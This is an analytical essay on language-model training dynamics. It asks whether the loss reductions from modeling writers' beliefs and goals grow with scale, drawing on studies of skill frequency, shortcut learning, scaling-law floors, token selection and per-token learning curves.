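The pressure to learn a skill is the share of tokens that need it multiplied by the loss it saves on each one. If one token in 10,000 needs a skill that saves 0.5 nats on that token, learning the skill lowers the average loss by 0.00005 nats. A training run of 10 trillion tokens, longer than OLMo 2's but shorter than Qwen3's, still contains a billion such tokens. The table repeats this calculation for other skills, using assumed frequencies.

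| Skill | Tokens that need it | Saving on each (nats) | Average saving (nats) | Cases in 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking a mistaken belief that settles a word | 1 in 100,000 | 0.69 | 0.000007 | 100 million |
| A rare skill | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 1 billion |
| Guessing which drug reviewer is writing | 1 in 200 | 0.22 | 0.001 | 50 billion |
| Knowledge of the writer that helps slightly with half of all words | 1 in 2 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 5 trillion |

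The skill in the last row has the least effect on any one token and the greatest pressure overall.

### What one token teaches

A language model first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and then converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score is

gradient = predicted probability − outcome

where the outcome is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. If a model gives "scheme" a probability of 0.6 and "reform" 0.4, and "scheme" comes next, the gradients are −0.4 and +0.4. Training moves scores against the gradient, so it raises the score of "scheme" and lowers that of "reform". If the model had given "scheme" 0.99, the push would have been 40 times weaker. The gradient for every weight in the network is built from these errors, so a token that the model already predicts well teaches it almost nothing.

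Michaud and colleagues recorded the Pythia models' losses on about 10 million tokens and found that losses near zero were by far the most common. These contributed little to the average loss, which came mainly from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, meaning the model had given them probabilities between about 1/32 and 1/1,024.

However, a high loss doesn't mean there is anything left to learn. *Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) continued pretraining TinyLlama on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and tracked the loss on about 320,000 test tokens. The loss stayed low for 51 percent of them and stayed high for 11 percent, probably because much of the loss on those 11 percent was irreducible. It fell notably for only 26 percent and rose for the other 12 percent.

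The errors on irreducible tokens are large but cancel out. Suppose 60 percent of letters about the plan come from opponents, who always write "scheme", and 40 percent from supporters, who always write "reform". A model that can't tell the two kinds of letter apart does best by giving "scheme" a probability of 0.6. The gradient for the score of "scheme" is then −0.4 in opponents' letters and +0.6 in supporters' letters. These average to zero across all the letters, so they cancel in a weight that responds to both kinds in the same way.

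The updates don't cancel in a weight that acts on an activation that differs between the two kinds of letters, such as one that is higher after the word "bureaucrats". If opponents use that word more often, their letters push the weight consistently in one direction. So training can teach a model to infer the writer's side if the earlier text reveals it and the model's activations already reflect some of the difference.

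### Small gaps over a long text

A loss gap of 0.01 nats per token between two models is barely noticeable on any one word. Over 1,000 tokens it adds up to 10 nats, which makes a typical text of that length about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times likelier under the better model.

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, use this reasoning in what the research group Epoch AI calls its Direct Approach to forecasting AI. They ask how long a text a judge must read before deciding whether a person or a model wrote it. For an ideal judge, the evidence grows on average in proportion to the model's excess loss:

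ln(probability under human writers / probability under the model) ≈ number of tokens × excess loss per token

A judge who starts undecided and wants to be 99 percent sure needs ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, of evidence. At 0.01 nats per token, that takes about 460 tokens. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that people gather evidence more slowly than this, and Epoch's staff guessed that the slowdown was probably between 10 and 290 times. If it is 50 times, a person would need about 23,000 tokens.

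If modeling a pattern saves 0.00005 nats per token, an ideal judge could tell text that follows the pattern from text that doesn't after about 92,000 tokens, the length of a novel. Ten trillion tokens of training text contain about 100 million times that much. A learner needs more evidence than this judge, who knows in advance which pattern to look for, but the training text still seems to contain more than enough for even a very rare skill.

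Training doesn't necessarily give such a skill priority. The 10 nats saved on a 1,000-token text are only about 0.5 percent of its loss if the average is 2 nats per token, and the skill competes for weights with others that save more.

### Frequency, capacity or difficulty

In the theory of Michaud and colleagues, a network may fail to learn a skill because it is too small to hold it, or because the training text contains fewer examples of the skill than some threshold. Training may also end too soon for the network to learn a rare skill, if the number of steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency.

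They don't estimate the threshold for language, but a study of facts gives some idea of it. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single linear formula could approximate how a model gets from subject to answer for each kind of fact, such as countries' largest cities or companies' headquarters. The formula worked almost perfectly once the subjects and answers had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. It didn't matter when in training a model reached that count.

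OLMo's training text has about 2 trillion tokens, so 1,000 appearances is about one per 2 billion tokens. A skill needed for one token in 10,000 would come up a billion times in a run of 10 trillion tokens, a million times that threshold. Some facts need fewer than 1,000 examples. OLMo-7B could name the constellation of 84 percent of the stars it was asked about, although a star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average. The linear formula worked poorly for these facts.

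However, associating two names is about the easiest thing a model can learn. The Pythia models stayed at chance on the false belief task, even though they were trained on 3 million relevant examples if one token in 100,000 depends on a mistaken belief. That frequency is a guess, but it would have to be 3,000 times too high for the models to have had only 1,000 examples. They therefore probably didn't fail for lack of examples.

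The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 hardly improved on the task despite far more training than the 7-billion one needed, which suggests that the smaller model lacked capacity. But with the exponent that Michaud and colleagues measured for Pythia, a skill needed on one token in 100,000 would be only about the 4,000th most common. A model with a billion parameters could devote 250,000 of them to each of the 4,000 most common skills. If that is enough parameters for one skill, the main obstacle is difficulty, and larger models may find difficult skills more easily. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks learn more efficiently and that their model leaves this out.

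### When a shallow cue works first

How strongly training pushes a model to learn a skill also depends on what else the model has learned. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how reliably a feature predicts the answer from how easily a network can extract it. A shortcut is a feature that is easier to extract than another but less reliable.

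Suppose a model without the relevant skill gives the right word a probability of 0.60, and the skill would raise that to 0.99, lowering the loss on that word by 0.5 nats. If the model first learns a shallow cue that raises the probability to 0.95, the skill can lower the loss by only 0.04 nats more, about a twelfth as much. The cue also reduces the error that drives learning from 0.40 to 0.05.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) describe a case where this goes badly in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. They gave models a shuffled list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, which has several arms running out from a central point. The models had to write the path from the center to a given endpoint. To choose the first step, the model must work out which arm the endpoint is on, for instance by tracing the path backwards. For every later step, it only has to find the previous point in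 the list and copy the point it connects to.

Transformers and Mamba models trained on 200,000 examples fit the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they chose the right arm only as often as guessing would, about one time in five when there were five arms. Given a wrong first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end.

With five arms, guessing the first step adds 1.61 nats of loss in every example, which is enormous by the standards of the table above. The models still failed to learn it, and Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute this to the lack of partial credit. Once the model can predict the later steps by lookup, only the loss on the first step can teach it to trace the whole path backwards. If it gets any part of the tracing wrong, it ends up at an arbitrary point and does no better than guessing, so nothing guides it towards the full solution.

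Results from two changes to the training support this explanation. When the models wrote the path from the endpoint to the center, every step was a simple lookup, and even models trained from scratch learned the task. When the researchers hid the earlier steps of the path during training, which made the lookup impossible, most models couldn't fit the data at all. On some of the easier graphs, though, models learned to get the first step right.

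Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that something similar happens with stories. An author may plan a character's past before writing the opening conflict, then reveal that past later to resolve the conflict. By the time a model predicts the resolution, it has already read about both the conflict and the past, so it could learn to predict the resolution from them without ever learning that the author planned them together. Bachmann and Nagarajan didn't test this conjecture. Stories also differ from the graph task, where the prompt always states the endpoint. If nothing before the conflict hints at the author's plan, the model can't reduce the loss that comes from not knowing the plan when it predicts the conflict.

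Many inferences about writers do lower loss even when they are incomplete, since even a few words hint at which side a writer is on. Detecting a lie may be more like the graph task, because it helps predict an answer only if the model has also learned the truth.

Later work on the graphs suggests that the failure is specific to the setup. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) called it an open question whether models like these can learn the original task through ordinary next-token training. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also found chance-level performance on that task but reported success when all the examples come from one fixed graph that the model has stored in its weights.

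In other experiments, shortcuts delay learning without preventing it. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) trained transformers on sequences of symbols from random processes. The models tended to predict the next symbol first from how often each symbol had appeared so far, and later from which symbols had followed the current one. Models trained on data where overall frequencies were useless learned the second, better method faster, even when tested on the original data.

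Shortcuts can also make a model worse at a skill it seems to be learning. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* found that simple rules could solve four of eight theory of mind datasets. One of the four asks what one person thinks another person thinks, and the answer was nearly always where the object was when the first person named left the scene. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on another of the four raised its score on that dataset from 49.5 percent to over 93, but lowered its score on the first dataset from 38.5 percent to under 33. The model had already been tuned to follow instructions, and it was trained on a single artificial dataset. Web text is much more varied, so a rule that fits one kind of story is less likely to work everywhere.

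### One writer model, many kinds of token

The main reason to expect a model to learn deeper modeling of writers, even when shortcuts are available, is that it can reuse an inference about a writer. A phrase-level cue, such as expecting "scheme" after "so-called", helps with one kind of token, while an estimate of which side the writer is on helps with every word that the two sides use differently.

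Suppose 50 such words each occur once in 100,000 tokens, and a model using shallow cues could still save 0.04 nats on each occurrence. Each word then offers a saving in average loss of 0.0000004 nats per token, and all 50 together offer 0.00002. A better estimate of the writer's side improves the predictions of all 50 words, so their gradients tend to push the weights that compute the estimate in similar directions. In a transformer, errors on later words also adjust how the model processes the earlier text it draws on, so many later words can help train how it processes each clue to the writer's side.

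Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a formula for when a deeper solution should replace a shallow one. They treat a learner as choosing the model with the lowest total cost:

total cost = length of the model's description + number of examples × excess loss per example

Simple models are better when there is little data, because the model's description makes up most of the total length. A more complicated model becomes worthwhile once its combined saving over the examples exceeds the extra length of its description. By this standard, a skill that saves 0.00005 nats on each of 10 trillion tokens saves 500 million nats, or 720 million bits. That would justify the skill even if describing it took 45 million 16-bit parameters.

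One experiment tested the idea on images of handwritten digits from several hidden sources. A network had to classify each digit as smaller or greater than 5. It could use the digit's color, an easy but unreliable cue, or its shape. It could also learn to recognize watermarks that identified the image's source, which required memorizing many patterns. The best possible predictor averages over the sources, just as an ideal language model averages over writers. As the amount of training data grew, the networks moved between solutions in the order the theory predicted.

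The experiment is a good analogy for writer modeling but limited evidence about it, because the networks classified images and the theory doesn't account for limited capacity or the difficulty of finding a solution. That difficulty is why the models failed at the graph task.

Evidence from natural language also suggests that models learn shallow patterns first, then more complex ones. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) made altered copies of a text dataset that preserved only the interactions among up to a chosen number of tokens. Transformers soon stopped improving on the simpler interactions but continued to learn those among more tokens, though these needn't involve anyone's mind.

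Reuse also favors surface traits such as topic and register, which affect far more words than a writer's opinions do. Training encourages a model to learn about a writer's beliefs and goals only to the extent that they improve its predictions beyond what topic and register alone allow.

### Training on selected tokens

If many tokens teach a model nothing useful, leaving them out of the loss should speed up learning. Lin and colleagues tried this with mathematics. They first trained a reference model on 500 million tokens of high-quality mathematical text, some of it written by GPT models. They then gave each token in the ordinary web pages a score:

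score = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

A high score indicates that a model with more mathematical training can predict the token better. An inherently unpredictable token should be hard for both models and so score near zero. The model in training processed every page in full, but only the highest-scoring 60 percent of tokens counted towards its loss.

After this training, the 1.1-billion-parameter model averaged 38.1 percent on nine sets of mathematical problems, compared with 21.6 percent after ordinary training on the same pages. For Mistral 7B, with 70 percent of tokens selected, the average rose from 55.8 to 66.2 percent. Accuracy improved as the loss on the selected tokens fell, but not as the loss on the others fell. Lowering the average loss can therefore be quite different from learning a particular skill.

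Much of the gain came from the curated text. When the reference model had trained only on the same web pages, selection added just 2 to 3 points. The method used the curated text to determine which skill to favor, and ordinary pretraining has no such guide.

Later methods apply similar ideas mostly after pretraining. *ssToken* (2025) selects tokens for fine-tuning on sample answers by combining an excess-loss score with a measure of the model's attention, and finds that keeping about 60 percent of tokens generally works well. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) selects tokens from both the prompt and the answer. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) has a model reason about selected tokens and uses the ordinary loss for the predictable majority of tokens.

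Ordinary training can reach similar results with more text. DeepSeekMath, another 7-billion-parameter model, averaged 68.4 percent on the same nine sets of problems after ordinary training on 500 billion tokens of mathematics. The Mistral model averaged 66.2 percent after 15 billion tokens with selection. The comparison is rough because the two models differed in their starting points and training text, but it suggests that, at least for mathematics, spreading the training signal over many unhelpful tokens slows the learning of a skill more than it prevents it.

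## Does the writer's share grow as models get larger?

Larger models are better at tracking what a character has seen, at least between 1 and 32 billion parameters in the OLMo 2 family. They are also better at grammar, arithmetic and remembering capital cities, so this doesn't show that modeling minds makes up a growing part of what they learn. Whether it does depends on how much reducible loss remains at each size and which tokens it falls on.

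### How much loss is left to remove

The formula that DeepMind published with its Chinchilla models in 2022 splits the loss into a floor and two terms. One term shrinks with the number of parameters, N, and the other with the number of training tokens, D:

loss(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Arora and Goyal quote 1.61 for E, but the difference doesn't affect the two shrinking terms. For the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the parameter term is 0.083 nats and the data term is 0.163. The total loss is therefore 1.94 nats, about 0.25 above the fitted floor.

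This limits how much the writer's share of the total reduction can still grow. Guessing uniformly over 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8 nats, so Chinchilla had already removed 8.9 of the 9.1 nats that the best possible predictor could remove. Even if all of the last 0.25 nats depended on modeling writers' minds, removing them would raise the writer's share by less than 3 percentage points. The improvement share, by contrast, could in principle reach 100 percent. The removal share could also change without any change in loss, if a larger model replaced a shallow cue with an inference about the writer that predicts equally well.

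The 0.25 nats figure is uncertain. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) lists two sets of constants for the formula, the original and a 2024 re-estimate by Besiroglu and colleagues. The re-estimate puts the floor at 1.82 nats, so the same model is only 0.16 nats above it.

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) fitted one common loss floor to five families of open models. They used web pages from August 2026 to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. The best fit was 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The range is capped at the loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, because the floor can't be higher than a loss that a model has already reached. Without that cap, the fit would have allowed a floor of 0.352.

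At about four bytes per token, the range is 0.29 nats per token wide, which is more than the gap between Chinchilla's loss and its floor. The DeepSeek model's loss on this text could still fall by anywhere from almost nothing to 0.3 nats per token. The best fit implies about 0.07.

The estimated floor also depends on the formula used. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models of computer code. Chinchilla's gave a substantial floor, and the newer Farseer formula gave one close to zero. The paper supports a low floor by noting that most long stretches of code occur only once in the training set, so the token that follows each of them is certain. But that certainty applies only to this training set, since another programmer could have continued the same file differently.

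For English, the disagreement goes back to Claude Shannon's guessing games. As Scheibner and colleagues recount, Shannon thought that uncertainty about the next character levels off after about 100 characters of context. Hilberg argued in 1990 that Shannon's data also fit a curve that keeps falling in proportion to one over the square root of the context length. If that curve continued forever, the uncertainty would approach zero as the context grew.

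Researchers can measure some of the reducible loss without knowing the floor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training text. Averaging the log-probabilities of such models gives better predictions, and any loss this removes must have been reducible. At 1 billion parameters, averaging many models would lower the loss by 0.02 to 0.03 nats per byte, or roughly 0.1 nats per token. In the Pythia models, disagreement between seeds shrank more slowly with size on tokens that were harder to predict. Knowledge of the writer would matter most on tokens like these, where the context leaves several continuations open, but so would knowledge of many other things.

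### Two laws from 2026

Chinchilla's formula adds the two shrinking terms, so extra text should help a small model exactly as much as a large one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 100 to 400 million different tokens, which the models read repeatedly. The benefit of extra text grew with model size. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a law, based on the Quantization Model, that joins the two terms:

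loss(N, U) = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

U is the number of different training tokens. The new law assumes that the number of skills a model learns depends mainly on whichever is scarcer, parameters or text, and ρ sets how sharply the limit switches from one to the other. When the researchers fitted both laws to the smaller amounts of text and predicted the losses at 400 million tokens, the typical error was 0.006 nats for the new law and 0.031 for Chinchilla's.

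This may be why the smallest OLMo 2 model hardly improved on false belief tasks despite training on a lot of text. The law is much less informative about how much loss remains. Its fitted floor of 0.306 nats per token, less than a fifth of Chinchilla's, is an extrapolation far beyond anything the researchers measured. The 1.4-billion-parameter model still had a loss of 3.35 after training on 100 million tokens.

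In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derived the effect of data in four steps from two properties of the text.

1. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, approaches its limit in proportion to n^−γ.
2. The strongest correlation between tokens n places apart falls in proportion to n^−β.
3. In a sample of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is proportional to P^−1/2. A model can therefore only learn to use tokens up to a distance at which the correlation still exceeds the noise, and that distance grows as P^(1/(2β)).
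4. If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its remaining excess loss is proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

The predicted exponents closely matched the measured ones for GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models on TinyStories and a set of Wikipedia articles, especially with long contexts. The value of γ was 0.325 for the stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia, so doubling the usable distance leaves 80 and 83 percent of the excess loss, respectively. Lufkin and colleagues found that each doubling of context helps about 80 percent as much as the previous one, which implies nearly the same exponent.

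On this account, training on more text lowers the loss by letting a model use clues from further back, which would include early hints about the writer. The theory gives no reason for these hints to become more important relative to other clues. Its correlations are between pairs of tokens, so a name and an opinion that each recur after 500 tokens count in the same way.

### How many more skills?

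Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models. If we take that exponent at face value, the Quantization Model implies that a model must learn about 4,200 times as many skills (2^(1/0.083)) to halve its reducible loss.

A model with the thousand most common skills would need 4.2 million skills to raise the share of tokens it can handle from 46 to 73 percent. The rarest of the new skills would be useful on about one token in 190 million. Working out which side a letter-writer is on is useful far more often than that. A skill that rare might be knowing what one minor columnist thinks about one subject. Taken literally, then, the theory implies that larger models mostly gain knowledge of particular things, which can include particular people's opinions.

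The figure of 4,200 is very sensitive to the floor. Michaud and colleagues fitted the average loss and don't mention subtracting a floor. A curve leveling off towards a floor looks flatter than one falling towards zero, so leaving the floor in makes the exponent too small. The table compares Michaud and colleagues' figure with those from the two newer studies. Xu and colleagues' exponent comes from their fitted curve for a model of unlimited size.

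| Source | Floor | Exponent | Growth needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues, Pythia | None mentioned | 0.083 | 4,200 times |
| Xu and colleagues, own models | 0.306 nats per token | 0.143 | 130 times |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, Pythia | 0.317 nats per byte | 0.191 | 38 times |

The first two rows give growth in skills, and the last gives it in parameters. The two measures are equivalent if every skill uses the same number of parameters, as the Quantization Model assumes. The studies also used different texts. Even so, the two Pythia estimates differ by a factor of about 100, so the exact frequency of the skills a larger model would learn next is very uncertain.

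### Are the last bits the deepest?

Gwern Branwen argued in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, that models gain their most valuable abilities from the last small reductions in loss. Guessing characters at random gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter and space occurs lowers this to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. Sentences start to make sense at about 2 bits, and each further reduction of 0.1 bits is harder to achieve than the last.

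What remains after that is hard to see in the average loss. Branwen's example is a sentence about a woman called Janelle, who ate some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random loses one bit on that word. That adds less than 0.02 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters, although any reader would notice the mistake. Branwen put people's loss at about 0.7 bits per character and suggested that the gap between GPT-3 and people consisted of everything the model still got wrong, including the theory of mind needed to follow a dozen people scheming for power at dinner.

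By that standard, the gap has closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss on the August 2026 web pages was about 0.48 bits per byte. The comparison is loose because the texts differ and estimates of people's loss are rough. A model can also match people's average loss without understanding people as well as they understand each other, as in the guessing game that Shlegeris and colleagues ran.

The argument's first claim is that abstract abilities save little loss on average, which agrees with the earlier estimate of 0.000007 nats per token for tracking a mistaken belief. Its second claim, that most of the loss still left to remove depends on such abilities, doesn't follow from the first, because many other things also save very little. Suppose a model learns a million rare facts, each of which settles one token in 100 million and saves 5 nats there. Each fact lowers the average loss by only 0.00000005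 nats, but together they lower it by 0.05, which is 50 times the saving from working out which drug reviewer is writing.

Branwen considered this possibility too. One reason for doubt in the essay is that a model might keep absorbing "more and more literal data and facts" without ever reaching more abstract abilities. The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different problem in 2021, in *larger language models may disappoint you*. If the important abilities all come from the last tiny reduction in loss before the floor, the scaling laws may be right and still be almost useless for predicting when the abilities will arrive. The improvement might even be too small to detect without a far larger test set.

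Small changes in loss sometimes accompany large changes in test scores. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, adding training on randomly masked text lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter model's loss by only 0.03 nats but raised its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, from 45 to 55 percent. This is a poor example of a deep ability emerging, though, because guessing would score 50 percent.

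### Which tokens larger models improve on

As the Pythia models grow from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, they predict a growing share of tokens with almost no loss. But most of the average loss still comes from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits. These could include unpredictable word choices, names the model hasn't learned, and remarks whose purpose it failed to infer. We can't tell from the distribution of losses how many there are of each.

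Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens across more than 110 training runs. In 60 of these, they varied the model's size from about 400 million to 6 billion parameters and trained each model on 10 billion tokens. As size increased, a typical token's loss stayed level, dropped over a limited range of sizes and then leveled off. How quickly the average loss fell at a given size depended mainly on how many tokens' losses were dropping there. Michaud and colleagues had found that most tokens improve at several sizes. The two results may be compatible, because Wang and colleagues fitted one S-shaped curve to each token's loss, and a wide S can describe a gradual decline.

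Wang and colleagues also found that models learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first on average, then those from mathematics and factual text, and last those from reasoning, question answering and code. Models learned rare tokens later than common ones. They also learned tokens they could predict well only with a long context later than those they could predict from the last few words.

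The order by type of text counts against the idea that writers' minds dominate the late improvements, because opinions and personal aims should matter most in books and on web pages, and very little in code. The order by context length gives the idea some support, since a model often has to infer a writer's views from text far back in the document, but predicting a variable defined 300 tokens earlier in a program also takes a long context. The in-context learning score barely changed with model size, which suggests that larger models' advantage doesn't come mainly from learning more about a document as they read it.

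Several studies show larger models improving on rare words. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that frequent words accounted for about 48 percent of the total loss of the 160-million-parameter Pythia, but almost 70 percent at both 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. If the models were scored on the same text, the loss on rarer words went from slightly more than the loss on frequent words at 160 million parameters to less than half of it at 1 billion, so the models must have improved much faster on rarer words. This seems to contradict the paper's description of larger models as effectively ignoring the loss on rare words.

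Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, reached a similar conclusion by using models' probabilities to predict how long people take to read each word. Larger models predicted reading times less accurately, especially for the rarest words, because they had learned to predict those words better than readers could. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) describes a second explanation from earlier work, that larger models underestimate how long people spend on names. Both explanations are consistent with larger models knowing more facts and names than an ordinary reader. But the larger Pythia models in Jacobs and Grobol's study were closer to people when completing short sentences, so larger models' predictions aren't less human in every respect.

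There is also evidence that more than trivia remains to be learned. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) compared two models that differed in the scale of their starting weights. The better model's advantage was largest on tokens of moderate to high difficulty, which the paper describes as needing information from across the context and some reasoning. The hardest tokens were mostly noisy fragments and rare symbols that neither model could predict. A larger model might improve on different tokens, but the result shows that lower loss doesn't have to come mainly from memorizing oddities.

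None of these studies sorted tokens by whether they depend on the writer's beliefs or goals. My best guess is that writer modeling accounts for a somewhat larger share of the improvement in large models than in small ones, because small models have already learned most of the common grammar and phrases. But rare names, facts and code also account for some of the remaining loss, and the evidence that larger models improve on rare words is much more direct.

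### When models write the training text

Some training text now comes from other language models, which changes what a model can infer about the writer. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training on models' rephrasings of documents lowered the loss on ordinary web text. If a model rewrites the letters about the government plan, it may replace both "scheme" and "reform" with "proposal". The word then no longer reveals the writer's side, and knowing the side no longer helps predict the word. The letters still argue for or against the plan, so a model could infer the side from the arguments instead. Rephrasing could therefore make writers' opinions matter less for the loss overall, while the remaining clues to those opinions become less superficial.

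Cagnetta and colleagues' two datasets offer a slight hint about how model-written text differs from human-written text. Uncertainty about the next token fell faster with longer context in TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, than in Wikipedia. But simple children's stories would probably be easier to predict than encyclopedia articles, whoever wrote them.

Model-written text makes the writer's share easier to measure, because a model that generates text has an exact probability for every token it might have written. Researchers could have a model write thousands of letters, with a hidden instruction to oppose the plan in half of them and support it in the other half. From the model's probabilities under the instruction it received, they could calculate the exact loss of a predictor that knows the writer's side. To calculate the lowest possible loss for a predictor that doesn't know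 it, they could average the probabilities under the two instructions, weighted by how likely each instruction is given the letter so far.

The difference between the two losses would be the information share of that one opinion, with no need to estimate a floor. Models of several sizes could then train on the letters, and their losses would show how much of the inference each size had learned. The result would apply to people's letters only to the extent that the model expresses opinions as people do.
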